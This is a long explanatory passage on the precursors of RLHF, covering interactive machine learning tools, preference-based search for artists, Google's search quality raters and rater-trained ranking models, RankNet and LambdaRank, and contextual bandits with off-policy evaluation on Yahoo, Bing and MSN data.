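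Sadigh's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, also describes a test in which each person answered ten questions. People generally liked the resulting driving, but most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the test didn't show that the method could capture individual tastes. The work was much closer in scale to Akrour's than to Christiano's. It used five hand-chosen features and a known model of how cars move, and it planned trajectories directly without training a policy network.

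Sadigh's stated concern was the safety of robots and cars around people, and superintelligence was not among the reasons given for the work. But the Berkeley group had some connection to the people worried about advanced AI. Group member Anca Dragan had written a 2016 paper with Russell on robots that try to maximize a person's reward without being told what it is, and Christiano and colleagues described their own method as a special case of that paper's framework.

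## Interactive machine learning: people steering a learner through an interface

The contractors in the 2017 experiments answered the program's questions about clips they had not chosen. Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use software, had been building systems that gave the user much more control, an approach they called interactive machine learning. The user chose the examples, looked at what the program had learned from them, and corrected it until it was good enough.

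### Crayons

A program that responds to a hand in front of a camera must first identify which pixels show the hand. In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, Fails and Olsen (2003) wanted to let interface designers build a classifier for this task without knowing image processing. In their experience, adjusting one manually could take weeks or months.

Their tool, Crayons, works like a paint program. The designer makes a crayon for each class, such as "skin" and "background", and paints a few strokes on a photograph. The program trains a classifier on the painted pixels, uses it to classify every pixel, and shows the result as a transparent layer over the photograph. In one example, the first classifier labeled much of a hand as background. The designer painted more skin, the next classifier labeled some of the background as skin, and another round of painting corrected the error.

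A Crayons user sees each new classifier's results immediately and can add the next labels where it has just made mistakes. In ordinary labeling, people label examples that someone else has chosen, an engineer trains a model on them, and the labelers may never see the result.

For this to work, the program has to retrain in one to three seconds, on as many as 200,000 painted pixels. Fails and Olsen used decision trees, which classify a pixel by a series of tests such as whether its red value is above some threshold. To save time, the program looked for each threshold only in the middle 20 percent of the values. That made the program worse at learning, but users still reached a good classifier sooner because they could correct it more often.

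Five people with brief training built classifiers for four tasks, stopping when 98 percent of the pixels matched the researchers' handmade labels. The average time ranged from 39 seconds for finding a laser spot to 5 minutes and 20 seconds for finding skin. People who painted only a little between checks finished sooner than those who painted a lot. The test was lenient because it used the same pictures that the classifiers were trained on, and because a laser spot is so small that a classifier could probably reach 98 percent by calling every pixel background.

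### CueFlik

Fogarty, Tan and colleagues (2008), in *CueFlik*, applied the same idea to image search. Someone who searches for "stereo" and wants product photos can drag a few good and bad examples into a panel, and CueFlik learns a rule that reorders the results. The user can then apply the rule to other searches. It scores each image by

score = 1 − d₊ / (d₊ + d₋)

where d₊ is the distance to the nearest good example and d₋ the distance to the nearest bad one. An image at distance 1 from a good example and 3 from a bad one scores 0.75. "Distance" combines differences in color, edges, shape and texture, and CueFlik learns how much weight each should have. If the good examples are all yellow and otherwise unalike, and the bad ones aren't yellow, nearly all the weight goes to hue.

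Twelve people tried six versions of the CueFlik interface. Some versions showed all of the roughly 1,000 ranked results, and others showed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. With the shorter display, people made better rules from fewer examples in less time. Fogarty and colleagues suspected that people who could see the whole ranking kept correcting borderline images in the middle, and that these extra labels taught CueFlik irrelevant details.

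Many programs for choosing questions would select borderline images. Some versions of CueFlik also picked out images whose classification was uncertain, but this had no significant effect on the quality of the rules. With only twelve participants, the study could not rule out a modest benefit. Still, Christiano and colleagues later had similarly mixed results when they chose questions by uncertainty.

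People also successfully taught CueFlik rules such as "sports action shots", which could make it seem to understand what an image showed, although it had no such information. In a search for "football", action shots tend to be close-ups that show little of the field, and CueFlik had learned to detect features like those.

### Wekinator

The Wekinator lets musicians build instruments by demonstration. The player makes a gesture, assigns it a sound, repeats this for a few others, and trains a model that fills in the sounds between them. *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) studied seven composers over ten weeks, 21 students doing a course assignment, and a professional cellist who wanted a computer to recognize bow strokes.

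The cellist tried every version of each model and scored it from 1 to 10. Fiebrink and colleagues compared these scores with cross-validation accuracy, a standard measure obtained by training a model on part of the data and testing it on the rest. In four of the six tasks with enough versions to compare, the correlation was negative, between −0.44 and −0.74, so the cellist tended to give lower scores to versions with higher cross-validation accuracy.

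The problem was in the training data. In one early set, every example of one class had the wrong label. Because the mistake was consistent, a model could learn it and score well but still be useless. In other cases, the cellist had probably played each type of stroke on a different string, and the model had learned to recognize the string. Cross-validation can't detect such errors because the test examples contain them too. The cellist found them by playing, and eventually had a model worth a 10 for each of the four tasks.

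People also changed their minds about what they wanted. Twelve of the 21 students switched to different gestures, either because their first choice didn't work or because the model did something unexpected that they liked. Most of the composers started without a fixed set of gestures and chose them by exploring. The model's repeated errors showed the cellist that two of her bow strokes were too similar, and she improved her technique. In cases like these, an algorithm that treats every label as evidence about one fixed goal would learn the wrong thing from some of the earlier labels.

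### What people want to tell a learner

In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) reviewed a decade of such studies and argued that designers should study the people who teach a learner as carefully as they study the algorithm. One of the four authors, Bradley Knox, had developed TAMER.

Many algorithms treat the person as an "oracle" that answers any number of questions. In a 2010 experiment by Maya Cakmak and colleagues, people who taught a robot new concepts found its constant questions annoying, and some lost track of what they had taught it. When the robot asked only some of the time, or only when invited, it learned just as fast and people preferred it. Most liked deciding when the robot could ask.

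People also want to tell a learner more than whether it is right or wrong. Simone Stumpf and colleagues showed people, on paper, a program's reasons for sorting emails as it did, and let them respond however they liked. The roughly 500 responses included suggestions to add new features and how much weight to give existing ones. Researchers let users of the film website MovieLens answer a recommendation with requests such as "like this, but less violent", and 79 percent of participants wanted to keep the option. When Thomas Kaochar and colleagues let people teach a simulated drone by demonstration, examples or feedback, nobody used only feedback, and people generally gave it after teaching in some other way.

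Explanatory debugging lets people directly correct the reasons for a program's predictions. In an early version, a user could ask why a message had gone into "news" instead of "résumés", see that the program associated the word "job" with news, and drag a bar to change that. Most users made their classifiers significantly more accurate, though they had trouble choosing which of thousands of words to adjust. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested a later prototype in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. Participants understood the system 52 percent better than users of a conventional learner, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The method depends on a model whose reasons a person can read, such as a list of words with weights, which a deep network doesn't provide.

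### Searching by choice

In the systems above, people taught a program to recognize something. Other researchers used people's choices to create something new.

In interactive evolution, which Hideyuki Takagi surveyed in 2001, a person picks the designs they like from a varied set on a screen, the program makes altered and combined copies of them, and the person picks again. The main limit is that an evolutionary search can need thousands of generations, and people tire long before that. Picbreeder, a website that Jimmy Secretan and colleagues presented in 2008, spread the effort by letting visitors publish the pictures they had bred so that others could continue from them. In its basic form, interactive evolution uses each choice only to produce the next generation and learns no model of what people like.

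Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh (2007), in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, built a program that reuses every choice. It helps an artist set the numbers that determine how a computer-generated surface reflects light. These numbers interact in confusing ways, but an artist can easily see which of two images is closer to the intended look. Each round has four steps:

1. The program shows two images, and the artist clicks on the better one.
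2. The program fits a Gaussian process to all the choices so far. This is a probability distribution over functions that assumes similar settings have similar value to the artist. For every setting x, it gives a predicted value μ(x) and an uncertainty s(x), which is larger far from the settings the artist has judged.
3. The program searches for the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best value so far, μ_best.
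4. It shows that setting next to the one with the highest predicted value.

The formula for expected improvement is

EI(x) = (μ − μ_best) Φ(d) + s φ(d), with d = (μ − μ_best) / s

where φ is the bell curve and Φ is the S-shaped curve from Wilson's method. Suppose the best value so far is 1.0:

| Candidate setting | Predicted value μ | Uncertainty s | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight variation on the best | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
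| Untried but plausible | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Most uncertain, probably bad | −3.0 | 1.2 | Almost 0 |

The program would show the second candidate. A program designed to learn the artist's taste across the whole space would choose the third, wasting a question on a region the artist almost certainly dislikes. APRIL later balanced exploitation and exploration for robots in much the same way.

Five people used the program to find a given target among 38 materials. They needed an average of 8.6 clicks when it chose images by expected improvement, 17.9 when it chose the most uncertain image, and 18.4 when it chose images spread at random. Neither the participants nor the experimenter knew which method was running. However, the program was meant for artists, who would have only a mental image of the target, and that image might change as they searched.

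Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010), in *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design*, used the approach for animated smoke. Here they compared different ways of giving feedback, in 20 to 30 sessions each, with four numbers to set:

| Feedback | Average rounds | Animations viewed | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two animations | 8.5 | 14.4 | 0.36 |
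| State preferences among four | 7.6 | 24.9 | 0.22 |
| Score one animation from 0 to 1 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 0.31 |

The team had expected scoring to do badly because people's scales shift over time and depend too much on the first few examples. Scoring did take by far the most rounds. The team also called it less accurate, but its average error was slightly lower than that of choosing between two, and only the gallery of four was clearly more accurate. Choosing between two saved viewing time, but users complained that it let them express too little.

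Finally, the team used earlier sessions to predict which settings people tend to like. With these predictions, the average search took 6.5 rounds instead of 11.3, and people rated the results as closer to what they had in mind. All the sessions with predictions came after those without, so practice may explain some of the gain.

### What reached RLHF

Christiano and colleagues cited Picbreeder and Brochu's 2010 paper in a brief mention of work that optimizes for human preferences outside reinforcement learning. Brochu's work had more in common with their method than that mention suggests. By 2007 his group, whose stated aim was to save artists' time, had a program that inferred a hidden score from people's choices and searched for whatever scored highest. But the program searched for one good setting of a few numbers and did not train a policy. It also used Gaussian processes, which become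 slow with large amounts of data. This didn't matter to Brochu's group because they considered more than 50 questions per user unacceptable.

Later RLHF researchers adopted some of the same practices, apparently for their own reasons. Like the users of Brochu's gallery, InstructGPT's raters judged several answers at once instead of two. InstructGPT was also trained on demonstrations before feedback, the order Kaochar's participants had generally chosen for their teaching.

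InstructGPT's raters ranked answers, gave each one an overall score, and marked problems such as made-up facts. But the reward model was trained only on the rankings, so it couldn't use the marks to learn why raters had placed an answer lower.

RLHF also split the Crayons user's job between raters and researchers. Raters supply the labels, while researchers examine the trained model, decide what is wrong with it and request more data. When the robot hand only seemed to grasp its object, the researchers changed the image. This division makes it possible to collect tens of thousands of judgments, but a rater who misunderstands the task can't discover the mistake by trying out the trained model, the way the cellist did.

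The goal can shift in RLHF too. Ouyang and colleagues revised their raters' instructions during the project as they better understood what they wanted to measure. They told raters labeling the training data to put helpfulness first, but told those doing the final evaluation to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. As with the Wekinator students, some of the model's training labels reflected an earlier idea of what it should do.

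## Search quality raters and the models trained on their judgments

Search companies made judging a program's output a paid job. Google (2008) described trained evaluators in many countries who rated single results or compared two full sets of results side by side. Search Engine Land's *The human side to Google search evaluations* gave an early estimate of more than 10,000 evaluators. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, testified in October 2023 that there were about 16,000. RLHF relies on very similar work, so it matters whether search companies used these judgments only to test their systems or also to train them.

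### From a query to a grade

Google uses samples of user queries for testing. When a sample includes a query such as "how to clean a cast-iron pan", a rater picks up the task on an online platform. The task page shows where the user was, because the right answer to some queries depends on location. Following Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the rater grades the results, reports duplicates and can release a task they cannot complete.

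Raters have to study these guidelines and pass a test on them before they start. A 125-page version leaked in 2011. Google first published the full 160-page text in November 2015, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Publishes The Full Version Of The Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* reported that a later update took the text from 170 pages to 181, with more on spam and on how to grade results that fit only an unlikely meaning of the query. Nayak called the guidelines Google's "product spec" for search.

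Raters give each page two grades, which Shepard's *Introducing the Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard* summarizes for website owners. Page Quality, from Lowest to Highest, covers the page itself, including the expertise behind it and how far a reader can trust it. Needs Met, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets, covers how well the page serves the searcher. An expert guide to polishing copper could deserve a high Page Quality grade and still get Fails to Meet for a query about cleaning a cast-iron pan.

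Google has kept revising its guidelines for search quality raters. In November 2023, it simplified the definitions of the Needs Met grades and added guidance on forum pages and short videos (Google, *Search quality rater guidelines update*, 2023).

### From grades to a decision

When engineers propose a change to the ranking, they often start with a side-by-side test. According to Google's overview of its rater guidelines, a rater sees one set of results from the current version of search and another from the changed version, and checks how well each matches the query. The rater then says which set is better and why.

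Engineers may also try the change on a small share of real users, usually starting at 0.1 percent. Experienced engineers and analysts review all the data, along with legal and privacy experts, and approve or reject the change. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* gives the totals for 2023, the most recent official ones. Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year* gives the totals for 2016:

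| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Search quality tests | 130,336 | 719,326 |
| Side-by-side experiments | 18,015 | 124,942 |
| Live traffic experiments | 9,800 | 16,871 |
| Changes launched | 1,653 | 4,781 |

Side-by-side experiments grew about sevenfold in that time, while live experiments nearly doubled. These figures are counts of tests, and a single test can involve many raters and queries.

To track quality over time, Google combines raters' grades into an information satisfaction (IS) score from 0 to 100. It combines the grades for each query, then combines these across the sampled queries. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023) describes one version, IS4@5, which gives the top five positions weights of 1.00, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20. Oard was an expert witness for the governments that sued Google over its search monopoly. Google estimated that removing all of Wikipedia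 from its index would lower the score by about half a point.

Google could have relied on users' clicks, but Nayak testified that small improvements in page quality tended to make live experiment results look worse, partly because users still sought out clickbait. Google also checked whether the IS score predicted how much people used search, and found that usage rose roughly linearly with the score. The analysts warned that larger changes might not follow the same pattern.

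Google's staff knew the score had weaknesses. Oard quotes internal documents from 2018 and 2021 in which they wrote that raters may not understand technical queries, cannot judge how popular something is, and undervalue fresh results. The grades also depended on the page layout Google showed the raters. They saw mobile pages, where Google did better than Bing, but the two were comparable on desktop, according to a 2020 document.

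### Test collections and how far raters agree

The idea of grading results against queries came from librarians. In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon's group at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, built a collection of 1,400 documents, mostly on aerodynamics, and 225 questions. People judged which documents were relevant to each question. Anyone could then test a new search method on the collection without gathering more judgments.

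Assessors cannot judge every document in a large collection against every question, so the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology started in 1992, used a shortcut called pooling. Each participating system submitted a ranked list, the organizers merged the top of every list (often the first 100 documents), and assessors judged only that pool. The organizers treated everything outside the pool as irrelevant, which could be unfair to a later system that found relevant documents missing from the pool.

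Assessors often disagree about which documents are relevant. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (1998) had additional assessors repeat TREC judgments. She measured overlap as the number of documents both assessors called relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them did. If two people each pick ten documents and have six in common, the overlap is 6 / 14, or 0.43. The average overlap between pairs of assessors was between 0.42 and 0.49.

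But replacing one set of assessors with another barely changed the ranking of the search systems, with an average correlation of about 0.94 between rankings. A strict assessor lowers every system's score, so the ranking can stay much the same even when assessors often disagree about individual documents.

Comparisons between search systems are less reliable when the assessors don't know the subject. *Relevance Assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared judgments from experts who had written the search topics, experts who hadn't, and people who were neither. Using the last group's judgments changed how the systems compared, and the researchers doubted that such people could replace experts. Contracted web raters are usually in that last group, since they didn't type the query and may know nothing about the subject. This fits the complaint about technical queries in Google's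 own documents.

For simpler tasks, a few amateurs can replace an expert. In *Cheap and Fast—But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a total of about $26 for about 21,700 labels on five language tasks, such as scoring the emotion in a headline or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On the emotion task, averaging four workers' answers per item was enough to match a single expert.

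Pooling answers works because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each worker is right 75 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 84 percent of the time and a majority of five 90 percent. But if all of them misread the instructions the same way, adding workers doesn't help. Snow and colleagues also estimated each worker's reliability from items with known answers and gave more weight to the better ones, which improved the results further.

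### Scoring a whole list

A search engine returns a list, so its designers need to turn several grades into one number. The most common measure is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which Kalervo Järvelin and Jaana Kekäläinen introduced in the early 2000s. A common version first computes

DCG = Σ (2^g − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

where g is the grade of the page in position i. The numerator makes an excellent page worth much more than a fair one, and the denominator reduces the value of pages further down, which fewer people look at. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives NDCG, with a maximum of 1.

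Suppose the query about the pan returns three pages, which raters grade from 0 to 3:

| Position | Page | Grade | 2^g − 1 | log₂(i + 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forum thread | 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | Detailed guide | 3 | 7 | 1.58 | 4.42 |
| 3 | Shop selling pans | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The current order has a DCG of 7.42. The best order, with the guide first and the thread second, has a DCG of 7 + 1.89 = 8.89, so the current order's NDCG is 7.42 / 8.89 = 0.83. Ordering the pages as guide, shop, thread gives a DCG of 7 + 0 + 1.5 = 8.5 and an NDCG of 0.96. This scores higher than the current order, even with a useless page in second place, because the best page is first.

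NDCG measures only how well the engine ordered the pages it had. If the three best pages available had grades of 1, 0 and 0, listing them in that order would still give a perfect NDCG score of 1.

### RankNet

By the early 2000s, search engines had too many signals about each page for engineers to combine by hand. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (2005), Burges, Shaked and colleagues at Microsoft trained a neural network to combine them. Their method, RankNet, scores each page for a query and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to compute the probability that one page should rank above another. It trains with the same loss as a modern reward model.

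Microsoft's raters had graded pages one at a time, so a program turned the grades into pairs. The three grades for the pan query make three pairs: guide over thread, guide over shop, and thread over shop. Suppose the network currently scores the thread 1.2, the guide 0.2 and the shop 0. Training raises the score of the page that should win each pair and lowers the other, with a force of 1 − P:

| Pair | Score gap | P | Force |
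|---|---|---|---|
| Guide over thread | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Guide over shop | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Thread over shop | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

The guide wins both its pairs and gets a total push of +1.18. The thread gets −0.73 + 0.23 = −0.50, and the shop gets −0.68. A page's score is meaningful only when compared with other scores for the same query.

Burges and colleagues trained and tested RankNet on 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine, with up to 1,000 pages each. Raters had graded at least one page per query from 1 to 5, and the researchers gave ungraded pages a 0. The network took 569 features as input, drawn from sources such as the page's title, address and text, and the wording of links to it. On queries held back for testing, a network with a hidden layer scored a higher NDCG over the top 15 results than one without, and both did better than the earlier ranking methods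 in the comparison. Microsoft then used RankNet in its web search engine.

RankNet gives mistakes at the top and bottom of the list equal weight, whereas NDCG depends mostly on the top. Training on NDCG directly is awkward because it stays constant until two pages swap places, then jumps. In 2006 Burges and colleagues proposed LambdaRank, which multiplies the force on each pair by how much swapping the two pages would change NDCG. Swapping the guide with the thread would change NDCG by 0.17, and swapping it with the shop by 0.10, so the push against the thread goes from 1.6 times as strong as the push against the shop to 2.6 times. LambdaMART uses the same forces to train a long series of small decision trees instead of a neural network. A combination of LambdaMART models won the main track of Yahoo's ranking contest in 2010.

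By 2005 a large company was fitting a neural network to paid raters' judgments with the same loss that RLHF uses today. It used far more data than the work on robots did.

### Did ratings also train Google's search?

Google's public position is that raters' grades "don't directly influence ranking". The antitrust case brought out a fuller account. One of Oard's slides adapts an exhibit from Google's side of the case that lists parts of the ranking system and the data behind them:

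| Component | How Google used rater scores |
|---|---|
| Navboost | To choose parameters that maximize the ratings of the resulting lists |
| RankBrain, DeepRank | To fine-tune the model |
| QBST, term weighting | To train how the component's output feeds into the ranking |
| RankEmbedBERT | As training data, along with documents, queries and click logs |

Notes in a U.S. Department of Justice exhibit describe the same practice for simpler parts of the system. For most ranking signals, engineers use regression to fit a formula to data such as page content, clicks and raters' labels.

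In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He emphasized user data, which he called "a critical input" at every stage of the search process. The ruling on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), found that the ranking model RankEmbed and its successor, RankEmbedBERT, rely mainly on a share of 70 days of search logs and on scores from human raters. Google trained RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models needed, and the model gave better results, especially for rare queries.

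The court ordered Google to share the click and query data behind these models with qualified competitors, but not the raters' scores, which the plaintiffs had agreed to leave out.

Google's public statement is still defensible if "directly" is read strictly. A rater's failing grade for the shop's page becomes one of many examples used to adjust a model, rather than moving that page down itself. The model then changes the order of pages no rater has seen. A reward model extends people's judgments to new cases in the same way. However, Google never used a single learned scorer for the whole ranking. Nayak testified that Google feeds the outputs of its deep networks into a larger formula as additional signals, so that engineers can still understand and control the result.

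Some teams used raters only for testing. According to internal Google slides (2023), staff who worked on predicting clicks tuned their systems on user feedback and reserved human evaluation for "system-level testing".

The trial exhibits are limited evidence about the years before 2017. They describe how these components worked around the time of the lawsuit and don't establish when Google first trained on ratings. Google announced RankBrain in 2015, but RankEmbedBERT is named after BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. RankNet is better evidence for the early period.

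Training on ratings also made the ratings a less reliable test of search quality. Google's expert, Edward Fox, had measured a gap of 3.9 IS points between Google and Bing. Oard objected that Google was "teaching to the test", because it had tuned its ranking to raise that score and Bing had not. The objection is sound, though his slides don't show how much of the gap the tuning explains. RLHF has a similar problem when a policy exploits its reward model.

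### What a ranker could not do

A ranker can only order existing pages. If nobody has written a good page about cleaning cast iron, even a perfect scorer can't produce a good result. RLHF instead uses the scorer to train a policy that writes new text. The search engines of 2005 had no such policy, and a model that could write a useful paragraph on any topic was still many years away.

Microsoft's RankNet would not have worked on newly written text, because several of its features described a page's place on the web, such as its address and the links pointing to it. New text has neither, so a scorer for it would have had to rely on the writing alone.

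Outside the search companies, website owners studied Google's ranking and rewrote their pages to rise in it, and Shepard's scorecard exists to help them. Some of the rewritten pages were better and some were spam. A website owner has to guess what the ranking rewards and may wait weeks to see the effect of a change, whereas an RLHF policy gets a score for every answer it generates during training. Search companies had long experience of people exploiting a learned score, but they responded by changing the ranker and had no text-generating model of their own to train.

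### From search results to chatbot answers

After ChatGPT's release, Google needed people to judge its own chatbot, Bard, and turned to contractors that already supplied it with raters. Alba (2023), in Bloomberg's *Google's AI Chatbot Is Trained by Humans Who Say They're Overworked, Underpaid and Frustrated*, reported that workers at Appen and Accenture were reviewing Bard's answers for as little as $14 an hour. They described complicated instructions and deadlines as short as three minutes. In May 2023 an Appen worker had written to the U.S. Congress that this pace would make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product.

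GlobalLogic, another contractor, had employed "generalist raters" to assess Google's search results for years. In 2023 it added "super raters" for AI products, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, a summary of a Wired report. This group included writers and teachers, who also edited and rewrote answers from Google's Gemini chatbot and from AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. The contractor and general method were the same as in search, but many of the people were new, and rewriting an answer takes skills that grading a web page doesn't.

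A rater who joined GlobalLogic in 2024 told the Guardian that she saw a prompt and two responses, chose the response that best fitted the guidelines, and graded it for violations. Casilli reproduces the report in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. The task is close to the side-by-side test Google described in 2008, except that the responses are new text. The Guardian put starting pay at $16 an hour for generalist raters and $21 for super raters. One rater said that tightening constraints made her question the quality of her work.

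This continuity is good evidence that search companies could staff RLHF quickly once they wanted it, but weaker evidence that they would have invented it, because they assigned raters to chatbots only after OpenAI had demonstrated the method. Staffing wasn't a serious obstacle for OpenAI either, because it needed only a small team of contractors for InstructGPT.

Raters' older judgments of web pages also help determine which pages Gemini reads before it answers. When Gemini looks up facts on the web, it uses a Google system called FastSearch, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found to be based on signals from RankEmbed.

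## Learning from clicks, watch time and surveys

Search companies pay raters for each judgment, while users' clicks cost almost nothing. But a click is harder to interpret than a rater's grade, because it depends on what the site showed, where it appeared on the page and what else was there. Engineers developed ways to learn from clicks despite this, and several companies then concluded that more clicks were the wrong goal.

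### Choosing one headline

Suppose a news site has twenty articles and room for one large headline. For each visitor, the site has some context, such as age and location, and picks an article to show. It records whether the visitor clicks on that article, but there is no way to tell whether they would have clicked on one of the other nineteen. This is a contextual bandit problem, a simple case of reinforcement learning in which the choice doesn't affect what context comes next. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of them can find out which pays best only by playing.

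The site has to balance exploiting the article that looks best so far against exploring others that might be better. A simple method called ε-greedy shows a random article to a small fraction ε of visitors and the apparent best to everyone else. It wastes visits, because it explores articles that have already failed as often as new ones. LinUCB, an algorithm that Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) introduced in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, explores where it is uncertain. It shows the article a with the highest value of

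θ_a · x + α √(xᵀ A_a⁻¹ x)

Here x is a list of numbers describing the visitor, and θ_a is a list of weights fitted to past clicks on the article, so the first term is the estimated chance of a click. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by the constant α. The matrix A_a is the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over everyone who has seen the article, so the bonus shrinks as more visitors like this one see the article.

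If visitors fall into separate groups, the formula becomes simple. For an article that n people in the group have seen, the estimate is the number of clicks divided by n + 1, and the bonus is α / √(n + 1). With α = 1, two articles might compare like this for sports fans:

| Article | Times shown | Clicks | Estimate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match report | 99 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
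| Stadium plans | 24 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

LinUCB shows the stadium article, although that article has the lower estimate. If the next ten fans ignore it, its total falls just below 0.20 and the algorithm goes back to showing the match report.

Li and colleagues at Yahoo and Princeton tested the method on Yahoo's front page, which gave the large picture to one article at a time from a pool that editors kept changing. In May 2009 Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles to a random sample of visits. The researchers tuned each algorithm on one day of this data and tested it on about 36 million later events. They reduced more than 1,000 facts about each visitor, including age, location and past reading, to a measure of how closely the visitor matched each of five groups.

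Li and colleagues tested the algorithms by replaying the log instead of running them on live visitors. For each recorded visit, the program checks which article the new algorithm would have shown. If it matches the one Yahoo actually showed, the program records whether the visitor clicked and updates the algorithm with the result. Otherwise it skips the visit. With twenty articles, the chance of a match is one in twenty, whatever the algorithm or the visitor. The matched visits are therefore a fair sample, and Li and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate is unbiased if visits are independent.

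On the traffic where the site would use what it had learned, LinUCB got 12.5 percent more clicks than an ε-greedy method that used no information about the visitor. It also beat a policy that picked articles by their overall popularity, measured in hindsight. Most of the gain came from using the visitor's group, since a simpler method that kept separate click counts for the five groups, also with an uncertainty bonus, gained 11.6 percent. The more elaborate methods helped most when data was scarce. With 1 percent of the data, a version of LinUCB that shared some weights between articles gained 20 percent.

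### Why a log of past choices misleads

Few companies show random articles to everyone, and without random choices a log can point the wrong way. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) give an example from advertising on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They wanted to know whether a popular ad at the top of the page helps or hurts the ad below it. The table gives the share of pages on which users clicked the second ad, split by how many clicks Bing's model predicted for each ad:

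| | All pages | Low prediction for second ad | High prediction for second ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low prediction for top ad | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High prediction for top ad | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

A popular top ad seems to help the second ad when all pages are counted together, but seems to hurt it within each column. This is probably because people who search for something to buy click more on every ad, which raises both ads' predicted and actual click rates. Splitting the data by one cause still leaves others that nobody has thought of, so Bottou and colleagues didn't trust the within-column result either.

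Randomizing some choices and recording their probabilities solves this. Suppose a site shows a sports story to 90 percent of sports fans and 10 percent of other visitors, chosen at random, and an election story to the rest. After 1,000 visitors of each kind, the log looks like this:

| Story | Fans shown it | Fans' clicks | Others shown it | Others' clicks | Click rate in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
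| Sports | 900 | 180 | 100 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Election | 100 | 15 | 900 | 135 | 15.0% |

The sports story looks better, but mainly because the site showed it to people who like sports. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each reward by the probability of the choice that produced it:

V(π) = (1/N) Σ 1[π(x_t) = a_t] · r_t / p_t

The sum runs over N logged visits. The bracket is 1 if the policy π would have made the logged choice and 0 otherwise, r_t is the reward, and p_t is the site's probability of making that choice. The estimate for always showing sports is (180 / 0.9 + 2 / 0.1) / 2,000, or 11 percent. For always showing the election it is 15 percent, so the order reverses. The same log also gives an estimate of 17.5 percent for showing sports to fans and the election to everyone else, a policy the site never ran.

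Options the site rarely shows make the estimate unstable, since one click on an option shown with a probability of 0.01 counts as 100 clicks. An option the site never shows gives no information. Bottou and colleagues dropped the visits with the largest weights and calculated how much error this could introduce. PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, also reweights its data by a ratio of probabilities and limits the effect of extreme ratios.

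To test their approach, Bottou and colleagues randomly varied how good an ad had to be to appear above Bing's search results. They collected 22 million result pages over five weeks and used them to predict the effect of lowering that standard by 18 percent. Microsoft tried the lower standard on other traffic at the same time, and the measured changes in ads, clicks and revenue closely matched the predictions.

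Microsoft turned these methods into a general product, the Decision Service, which Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*. The service records the context, the choice, the probability of that choice and, later, the reward. On the home page of Microsoft's news site MSN, it chose at random 33 percent of the time and updated its model every five minutes. It got over 25 percent more clicks than the editors' ordering in one part of the page, and 5.3 percent more in another part that had ten times the traffic. MSN made it the default for logged-in users in early 2016.

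The team guarded against several ways click data can easily go wrong. Editors sometimes override the program's choice, for example for breaking news. When the team simulated a log in which 10 percent of entries paired the editors' choice with the program's probability, the policy's estimated performance was off by a factor of three. People also click on clickbait quickly, so a system that learns from each click as it arrives can temporarily favor it. To avoid this, the Decision Service waited ten minutes before learning from any MSN visit. Tastes also changed quickly. After two days, a policy trained on one day's news got only 46 percent as many clicks as a newly trained one.

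### Turning clicks into comparisons

Search engines show a list of links, so a click can be evidence about the links the user passed over. If a user reads from the top and clicks on links 1, 3 and 7, they have probably seen link 2 before choosing link 3. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) therefore treated clicks as comparisons: 3 beats 2, and 7 beats 2, 4, 5 and 6. The clicks don't show that the chosen links are good, since a better page may be at position 50, where the user never looked. Joachims used the comparisons to train the ranking SVM that Akrour's group later borrowed for robots.

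Every comparison extracted this way favors the lower link, so a program could satisfy all of them by reversing the list. Joachims added artificial comparisons that ranked each clicked page above 50 random candidates, partly to keep the new ranking close to the original ones. InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from its starting model serves a similar purpose.

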